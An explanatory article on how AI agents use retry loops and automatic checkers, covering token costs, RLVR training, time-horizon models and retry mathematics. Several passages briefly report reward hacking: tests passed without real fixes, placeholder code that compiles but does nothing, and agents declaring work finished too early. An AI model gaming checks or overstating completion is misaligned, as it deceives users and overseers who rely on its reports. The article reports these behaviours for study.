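# Automatic checkers, repeated attempts and token budgets: how far AI agents can get by trying again

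## What a retry loop is and what a checker does

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it uses tools, sees the results and acts again. Most of the tools are ordinary, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. Agents now write software, prove theorems and find security holes, and they tend to do best on tasks where a program can check whether they have succeeded. An agent that finds out it has failed can try again many times without waiting for a person.

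A checker accepts or rejects a result. It may be a program, another model or a person. How far an agent gets by trying again depends largely on how often its checker is wrong and how many resources each check uses.

### One task, step by step

Pylint, a tool that finds mistakes in Python code, comes with a smaller program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of the code's structure. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable holds. That report became one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects.

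An agent with this task typically searches the project for the code that draws the diagrams, reads those files and edits one of them. Then it runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Suppose one test fails because the new code crashes on a class without type hints. The agent reads the error message, changes the file and runs the tests again. It repeats this until the tests pass or it uses up its token budget, which is the most text it may read and write on the task. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.

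*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the control flow inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program around the model sends it a prompt, and the model answers with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop has no special step for retries. It handles a failed test like any other tool output, and the next edit like any other tool request. It also stops whenever the model writes a final message, whether or not the tests have passed. Telling the model to keep going until the tests pass therefore does not guarantee that it will, unless someone builds an outer loop to enforce the instruction.

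### Which parts cost tokens

Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query, so the agent pays for its history over and over. If the first prompt has $s$ tokens and each round adds $a$ more, then $n$ rounds read

$$ns + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 new tokens a round and 30 rounds, that makes 1.17 million tokens read, although the last prompt is only 68,000 tokens long.

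Caching reduces the cost of re-reading. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge much less for that part. Re-reading is still the largest expense. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke down the cost of running one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and cached history was the biggest cost in every phase of the work. They also traced a single 31-round run on a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The cost of re-reading rose slowly throughout, and spikes appeared when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote scripts. Output tokens, which include the model's reasoning and its edits, have the highest price per token, but there are far fewer of them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews the research up to November, gives the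 same ranking. A failed test run therefore adds to the bill when it happens and adds a little more in every later round, because its output stays in the prompt.

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can handle in one query, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Users pay for failed attempts too, so cost per completion is more informative than the price of one run. Cost per completion is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed. Marginal cost is the relevant figure when deciding whether to allow one more attempt. It is the extra spending from that attempt divided by the extra tasks it completes.

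### Carrying on or starting over

In a feedback retry, the agent starts from its earlier work and sees what the checker reported. A fresh retry has the agent start again from the original starting point, with nothing carried over from earlier failures.

The simplest feedback retry is one line of shell script. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published it in a post titled *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, after a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates the post to July 2025.

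```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The middle part reads a file of instructions and passes it to the agent Claude Code. The `while` part restarts the agent every time it stops, with no limit. Each pass starts with an empty context window, so the model has no memory of the previous one. But the disk still holds the half-built program, its tests, and a to-do list that the agent is instructed to keep current. The agent learns about earlier failures from these files. Huntley also has the agent write down why each test exists, because later passes won't have that reasoning in context.

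The line itself contains no checker, but Huntley's instructions tell the agent to run the relevant tests after each change. He calls anything that rejects bad code "back pressure", whether it is a compiler, a test or a security scanner. The line also has no stopping rule. According to HumanLayer, a loop that runs too long starts adding odd features, such as post-quantum cryptography.

Some mornings Huntley woke to code that no longer compiled. He could then write new instructions to rescue it, or restart the loop after running `git reset --hard`, a command that discards all changes since the last saved version. Resetting is close to a fresh retry, except that the loop restarts from the last saved version instead of the beginning.

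Feedback retries save work, but they help only if the model can use the feedback. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read failed runs of two older models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed. For OpenAI's later model o1 the figure was 2 of 32, though o1 gave up too early in 16. A fresh retry escapes a bad start, but the model must read everything again and may fail in the same way. METR combines both kinds of retry in its current evaluations, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts six independent runs of each task, and within each run the agent works through many steps up to a token and time limit.

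### Perfect and imperfect checkers

A checker can give a false pass, by accepting a wrong result, or a false rejection, by refusing a correct one. A perfect checker, which papers call an oracle verifier, never gives a false pass, but it may still refuse a correct result, for instance because it ran out of time. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) worry less about false rejections because the agent can keep producing solutions until the checker accepts a correct one. A false pass ends the search, and more computing will not expose it.

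Proof checkers come closest to perfection. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its core program, the kernel, is designed to accept a proof only if every step follows. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that had let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones, according to the Lean release notes (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with a different flaw in nanoda. Even without bugs, the kernel checks only the formal statement, and according to Lean's reference manual, this means something only if the statement matches what people intended.

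A unit-test suite checks a program only on chosen cases. SWE-bench Verified grades agents with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The hidden tests for the pyreverse task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. An agent that fixes the bug without using that name fails the tests, which is a false rejection. This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required such details. The rate would be lower across the whole benchmark, because the audit selected tasks that the model had sometimes failed.

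*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task that allows a false pass, from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Users of a web forum should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so a program that still requires one can pass. Some false passes are accidents like this. Others are reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the checker without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Huntley complains of similar behavior in Claude, which tended to write placeholder code that compiles but does nothing useful.

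VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark to promote, had used a language model to judge solutions to 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks. Based on the model's judgments, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

The judge in that study is itself an imperfect checker. A model acting as judge can consider what a patch is meant to do and so catch problems that no test covers, but it can also misread the patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives some idea of how far such judgments can differ from people's. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks as broken, while experienced engineers marked 249.

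Human reviewers are imperfect checkers too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted 68% of them. If adoption shows that a change was good, they wrongly rejected about a third. Part of this is taste, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. The setting may also have contributed, because the issues were old and the reviewers could not run their usual automated checks.

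### Coverage and time horizon

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of $k$ attempts solves. If an agent makes five attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds at least once on seven of them, its coverage at five attempts is 70%, no matter how many of the fifty attempts failed. A checker must still pick out the attempts that worked, and the agent can be sure of delivering correct results on all seven tasks only if that checker is perfect.

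Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by timing skilled people on each task and fitting the curve

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ the human time, $h$ the horizon, $\beta$ the steepness and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half when $t = h$. The horizon measures difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

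GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Fresh retries clearly help with the mixed group but may do little for the tasks it always failed. A handful of runs can't rule out success on the hundredth attempt, though.

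METR's tasks are also self-contained and scored automatically. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its time horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable. Time horizons also appear to vary widely by kind of work. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), puts those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Three classes of task

In his April 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted tasks by who can check them. The essay is about software engineering (SWE), but the division applies more widely.

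- **Tasks the agent can cheaply check itself.** Rewriting an existing program is a good example, because the agent can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare.
- **Tasks only the trainers can check.** The company that trains the model holds hidden tests or an answer key. It can use them to score the model, or to reward it in training (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR), but the agent cannot consult them while it works.
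- **Tasks that are hard for anyone to check.** Whether a line of research deserves another month is one of these.

Greenblatt leaves tasks out of the easy class if they are expensive to check. An engineer can measure whether a change speeds up a full-scale training run, for example, but each measurement requires an expensive experiment. An agent can make a task self-checkable by writing its own test suite and improving its program against it, to the extent that those tests capture what the user wanted.

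Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that agents can check themselves, tasks that only their trainers can check, and tasks that are hardest to check. His impression is that agents' performance drops far more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If so, being able to check its work during a task matters a great deal to an agent, beyond any training on gradable tasks. He bases this on large projects he ran and on demonstrations by others, not on a controlled comparison. He notes that tasks also differ in how much they depend on new ideas, which complicates the comparison because small repeated improvements help less when a task needs a clever idea.

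### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show how a retry loop must perform if each attempt has a given chance of success and the checker has a given error rate. Experiments that give one agent more attempts or a larger token budget test more directly whether real agents behave that way, but only on tasks that somebody knew how to grade.

Recorded runs show where tokens were used. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because a run may be long just because the task was hard. Bai and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing four runs of the same task. Hidden tests and human reviewers can expose false passes, but both can be wrong. Reports from real use, like Huntley's, cover projects much larger than most benchmark tasks, but their writers chose the projects, and people are less likely to write about a loop that produced nothing.

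## Why an automatic checker helps, in training and during the work

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that an automatic checker helps in two ways. The company building a model can train it on tasks that a program can grade, and the finished agent can use a checker to keep correcting its work. Many tasks offer both advantages, so an agent's success on them doesn't show which one mattered more.

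### Training on what the checker accepts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. Its best-known product is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. *OR Else* (2026) traces the method behind it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to the earlier DeepSeekMath. It works like this:

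1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs unit tests.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely.

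The size of the push depends on a number called the advantage. For answer $i$ with score $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.

Suppose the model gets two answers right out of eight. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward each right answer and slightly away from each wrong one. This requires a program that can check whether a solution is good, but nobody has to write one out.

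If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers will contain a success.

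A group with eight right answers is just as useless. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until every remaining group has mixed results. This saves computing, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves. Finer scoring can help, because eight failed programs may still have different scores if the checker reports what share of the tests each one passed. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that models fail to learn even though some of their answers are right and earn a reward.

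### Does training add ability or only reliability?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR lets models solve new problems or only makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally. If it only adds consistency, the base model could match the trained one given enough attempts and a perfect checker.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the coverage of base models and their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

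Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions.

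*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) called this hypothesis "adventurous" and argued that the training does encourage correct reasoning. Still, the crossover has appeared in later papers. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard training lost slightly more problems than it gained. The model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it could originally solve, and it newly solved 5.4%.

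Whether a solution is "within reach" of a model depends on the number of attempts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that no finite sample can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. If training raises a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in five, a theorist may say that it has only amplified an existing ability, but for somebody paying for attempts, the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

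The change inside the model can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose first-attempt accuracy on 120 competition problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through training. They let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. But a method that simply favors the base model's more probable answers recovered none of the gain on these problems, so greater confidence does not fully explain the improvement. The base model with substituted tokens also kept more of its original variety than the trained model did, and at 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 61.4%.

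Agents that use tools may gain more from training, because they can use one search result to decide what to search for next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using 100 questions that required two searches in sequence. Within 64 attempts, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 questions and the base agent solved 77. Only the trained agent solved five of the questions, and only the base agent solved one. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about a fifth of the time. The comparison with imitation training is more convincing. An agent trained to copy expert solutions to the same training problems solved 73 questions. There were nine questions that the reinforcement-trained agent solved and this agent did not, and one where the reverse was true.

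Several recent replies suggest that both sides are right about different situations. Qu trained small models on simple operations and then had them learn to combine these. Models that performed every operation reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of instruction in combining the operations was enough to make reinforcement learning work. Cai and colleagues used a similar approach in mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the limit of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary RLVR. This raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

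*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that training on hard problems most expands what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in areas where the base model is already strong, while in unfamiliar areas the model has less to forget.

These results suggest that plain RLVR mostly makes models succeed more often at tasks they already solve occasionally, and that it adds more when something else (a teacher, partial credit, a tool) first makes success possible. How far this applies to the largest models is uncertain, because Yue and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Zhang, Zhai and Cai used models of 8 billion or fewer.

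*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that retries help most on problems where a model finds right answers only rarely, and that training can eliminate these rare answers. A team that plans to make a hundred attempts per task should therefore compare models at a hundred attempts, because the model with the best first-attempt score may not be the best after a hundred.

### During the work, errors become recoverable

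Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

With a perfect checker after every step and up to three tries, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. The whole task then succeeds 99.9% of the time. The agent needs a second try on 2% of steps and a third on 0.04%, so this gain in reliability takes about 102 attempts instead of 100.

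The timing of the check matters a great deal. If the checker can check only the finished product, an agent that fails has to redo all 100 steps, and it needs seven or eight full runs on average to succeed once.

The example also assumes that a failed step can be undone and that each new try has the same 98% chance of success. A real agent may fail the same step three times for the same reason. If it always gets 98 out of 100 steps right and always fails the other two, its average is still 98%, but retrying doesn't help.

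Training can improve an agent's ability to recover from errors. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs of an agent before reinforcement learning with 100 runs afterwards. The trained agent more often solved a task after one of its commands had failed, and it more often read back what it had written to check it. But error recovery was still the weakest of the skills measured.

### The half-life model

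Without the checker, the 100-step example is close to a model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed for real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

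where $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the success probability. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%, and that the horizon for 99% is about a seventieth of it. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He inferred that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

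Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change:

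$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is Ord's model, and with $\kappa$ below 1 the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong and put the typical value for agents at about 0.6. The formula then gives these success rates:

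| Task length | Constant rate ($\kappa = 1$) | Agents ($\kappa = 0.6$) | Humans ($\kappa = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

The falling failure rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. Nobody observed it falling during a run, so it doesn't prove that agents catch their own errors. Ord had already noted another explanation in his original paper. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, mixing them produces a falling rate even when the rate within each task is constant.

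The choice of curve is also unsettled. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's logistic curve fitted seven others better. The two curves nearly agree around 50% reliability, but according to Ord, the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. The data therefore don't establish how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. METR (2026) has warned that as models approach the limits of its task collection, its results are becoming more sensitive to such choices.

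### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, made the broadest claim about checkers. He wrote that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that

- people agree on what a good solution is,
- checking a solution takes seconds,
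- many solutions can be checked at once,
- the check closely tracks the real quality of a solution, and
- solutions can be ranked, instead of only passing or failing.

Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. This problem meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve doesn't have to do well on any other problem, so it can tailor its search completely to this one.

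People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests lets people check a program without reading every line.

Wei supports the law with the history of benchmarks, most of which were easy to check and have since been solved. But he also observes that a benchmark needs the first four properties to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, and we can't tell from them how much slower progress on such tasks would have been. Wei also gives no scale for verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally.

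The all-wrong groups in RLVR show that easy checking is not enough for a model to learn. A program can grade answers to a very hard problem in a second, but a model that never solves the problem learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score. The fifth condition is so useful because a ranking lets the model learn from the best of several failed attempts.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Wei is mainly concerned with training, while Greenblatt puts more weight on the work itself, when an agent can keep improving a program against tests it wrote. Individual mistakes rarely ruin the project, because a later test can expose them. Several agents can write tests separately, which reduces the damage if one of them misunderstands the task. This works only if good tests are fairly easy to write, need few resources to run, and are informative enough that the agent can fix one thing at a time.

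He estimates that the 50% time horizon on such tasks, when they need no new ideas, is about 20 times as long as on METR's task collection, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. He put the horizon on 1 March 2026 between a month and several years of human work, for agents with a total budget similar to the cost of the human labor. He thought the horizon for 90% success was much shorter.

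Greenblatt also expects these horizons to grow faster and faster, since an agent that can notice and repair nearly all its mistakes has no natural limit on the length of its tasks. In the 100-step example, for instance, the agent has an even chance of completing 34 steps without a checker, but about 87,000 with a perfect checker and three tries, some 2,500 times as many. The gap between that and Greenblatt's factor of 20 suggests how much flawed tests and repeated errors limit real agents.

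Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from other people's demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself and early results from METR and Epoch AI, a research institute, on rebuilding existing programs, which later became the MirrorCode benchmark. He also ran his own trials, giving agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labor. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One product came close to a large commercial program in some respects and fell short in others. The code was poor, and the agents tended to declare the work finished too early. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities.

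The agents progressed much more slowly on an AI research task, although it also took little effort to check. They had to improve something that experts had already optimized, and they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding promising ideas and choosing between them. A test can show that a design is bad without showing how to find a better one. Small improvements won't lead to the better design if every route to it first makes the score worse. Greenblatt expects similar trouble with software that depends on clever algorithms or on many machines working at the same time.

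Trials like these can show that agents are able to do something, such as build a working compiler. They are much weaker evidence for a time horizon, because two projects that Greenblatt chose and has not named aren't enough to estimate a success rate. Without a controlled comparison, the factor of 20 also mixes the effect of checking with the effects of other differences between his tasks and METR's, so it is best read as an informed guess. The size of his surprise may be better evidence than the number, because he had published his earlier prediction and it turned out much too low.

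### Easy to check or easy to split up?

One reader offered a rival explanation in the comments on the essay. A huge team could do well at rewriting an existing program even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole. Each newcomer would pick a failing test, look at how the old program behaves, fix the new one and make sure that the other tests still pass. The project might take years of labor in total, but no single piece would need more than a few days of sustained work. The agent's real horizon would then be days or a week, and it would look longer because the task divides neatly.

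The commenter added that such a team would write code that is hard to maintain and would make many mistakes in anything the tests don't cover. Greenblatt, whose agents did produce low-quality code, broadly accepted the point and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon, defined this way, is only a few days. But he argued that agents with short horizons could still have a large effect if people can split important work into small pieces, and that agents may become unusually good at picking up a project from written notes.

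The two explanations overlap, because tests are part of what makes a project easy to split. A newcomer can safely change a program they barely understand only if something will reveal what they break. But the explanations predict different results. If checking matters most, agents should also do well on long tasks that have excellent tests but can't be divided, such as designing a single intricate algorithm. If division matters most, agents should struggle on those tasks, and more training on checkable tasks may not help much. The slow progress on Greenblatt's research task fits the delegation explanation, but it also fits his own point about new ideas. To find out which matters more, somebody would have to vary the tests and the divisibility of tasks separately.

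### When checking is harder than producing

Both Wei and Greenblatt rely on tasks that are easier to check than to do, and not all tasks are. Wei gives several counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

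In some mathematical problems, producing an example is much easier than checking one. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors can be extremely hard. It is also easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

In practice, the person who assigns the work can demand evidence along with it. Someone who produced a number by multiplying primes can supply those primes, and a programmer can write a program that obviously stops. A reviewer can reject anything too obscure to check and ask for another attempt. Proof checkers such as Lean depend on this, since the agent has to supply the proof.

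The reply is less convincing when the claim covers every possible case. An agent that reports a security hole can demonstrate the attack, which a reviewer can confirm quickly, but an agent that reports no holes may have nothing comparable to show. The test suites in Greenblatt's projects have the same weakness, because they cover only chosen cases. An agent that keeps changing its program until the tests pass may end up with one that fails only on untested cases.

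## The mathematics of trying again

Suppose an agent solves a certain task with probability $p$ each time it tries. Every attempt is a fresh retry that costs $c$, and a perfect checker stops the agent at its first success. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the agent succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p=0.3$ this gives 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. A 95% chance of success takes 5 attempts at $p=0.5$, 29 at $p=0.1$ and 299 at $p=0.01$.

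The average cost follows from the same failure probabilities. The agent always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability $1-p$, a third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. These probabilities add up to $1/p$, which is the average number of attempts, so a success costs $c/p$ on average. The number of attempts varies a lot between tasks. At $p=0.1$ the average is ten, but about one task in eight needs more than 20.

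Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change the average cost per completed task. With at most $K$ attempts, the agent spends $c\,(1-(1-p)^K)/p$ per task on average and completes a share $1-(1-p)^K$ of such tasks. Dividing the average spending by this share gives $c/p$ again.

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from recorded attempts. If $m$ of $N$ attempts at a task succeeded, the standard estimate, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use throughout, is

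$$1-\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded attempts that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The constant price of $c/p$ disappears once tasks differ. In an example from Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, half the tasks are easy, with $p=0.9$, and half are hard, with $p=0.1$. For 1,000 tasks, the first four attempts go like this:

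| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share that are hard | New completions | Cost per added completion | Cost per completion so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 2.0c | 2.0c |
| 2 | 500 | 90% | 90 | 5.6c | 2.5c |
| 3 | 410 | 99% | 45 | 9.1c | 3.0c |
| 4 | 365 | 99.9% | 37 | 9.9c | 3.4c |

The second attempt raises completion from 50% to 59%. It is much worse value than the first because most of the easy tasks are already complete. Tasks that have failed once have an average chance of success of only 0.18, so each additional completion costs about $c/0.18 \approx 5.6c$. With further attempts, this marginal cost climbs toward $10c$, the expected cost of completing a hard task.

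If every task had $p=0.5$ instead, the first attempt would complete just as many tasks, but the second would complete another 250 for the same 500 attempts. The cost per completion would stay at $2c$, so retrying raises it only because the tasks differ in $p$.

Huang's proof is short. Let $P$ be the success probability of a randomly chosen task and $G$ the average number of attempts that such a task receives before success or the limit. Writing $E$ for an average over tasks, the cost per completion is

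$$\frac{c\,E[G]}{E[PG]}=\frac{c\,E[G]}{E[P]\,E[G]+\mathrm{Cov}(P,G)}\;\ge\;\frac{c}{E[P]}.$$

Harder tasks receive more attempts, so the covariance is negative, which makes the denominator smaller. The covariance is zero only if all tasks have the same $P$ or the limit is one attempt. With a limit of two, the cost per completion rises by a factor of $1+\mathrm{Var}(P)/Q$, where $Q$ is the share of tasks completed. In the example, this factor is $1+0.16/0.59$, or about 1.27, which raises the cost from $2c$ to about $2.5c$. Huang found the same kind of rise in recorded agent runs.

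### When to stop

If each completion is worth $V$, allowing one more attempt is worthwhile when $V$ is greater than the marginal cost, which is the cost of the extra attempts divided by the number of completions they add.

If a completion is worth $6c$ in the example, the operator should allow a second attempt, which costs $5.6c$ per added completion, but not a third, which costs $9.1c$. An operator who looked only at the average cost per completion would keep going, because after three attempts it is still only $3.0c$, half of what a completion is worth.

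Under these assumptions, the marginal cost of a completion never falls, because each failure leaves a mix of tasks at least as hard as the one before. The operator can therefore stop at the first attempt where this cost exceeds the value of a completion. That point comes much sooner when some tasks are impossible. If the hard half of the tasks in the example had no chance of success, an added completion would cost about $12c$ on the second attempt, $112c$ on the third and over $1{,}100c$ on the fourth.

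The rule sets the same limit for every task. Someone who could tell easy tasks from hard ones would do better by retrying each easy task until it succeeded and never starting a hard one. An attempt at a hard task costs $c$ and returns $0.1\times 6c = 0.6c$ on average.

### Why coverage follows a power law

On a single task, the chance of having no success yet falls exponentially. At $p=0.5$, ten attempts leave a 0.1% chance of total failure, and twenty leave about one in a million. Coverage across a whole benchmark usually improves far more slowly. Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that coverage often followed the curve

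$$\log(\text{coverage})\approx a\,k^{b},$$

with $a$ and $b$ both negative. For the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they fitted $a=-1.33$ and $b=-0.43$. The curve then gives coverage of 83% at 100 attempts and 97.5% at 10,000, and the measured values were 82.9% and 98.4%. When coverage is nearly complete, $-\log(\text{coverage})$ is almost equal to the share of unsolved problems, so that share also falls roughly as a power of $k$.

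In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how exponential progress on every problem can add up to a power law across the whole set. They attribute it to the many benchmark problems that the model almost never solves.

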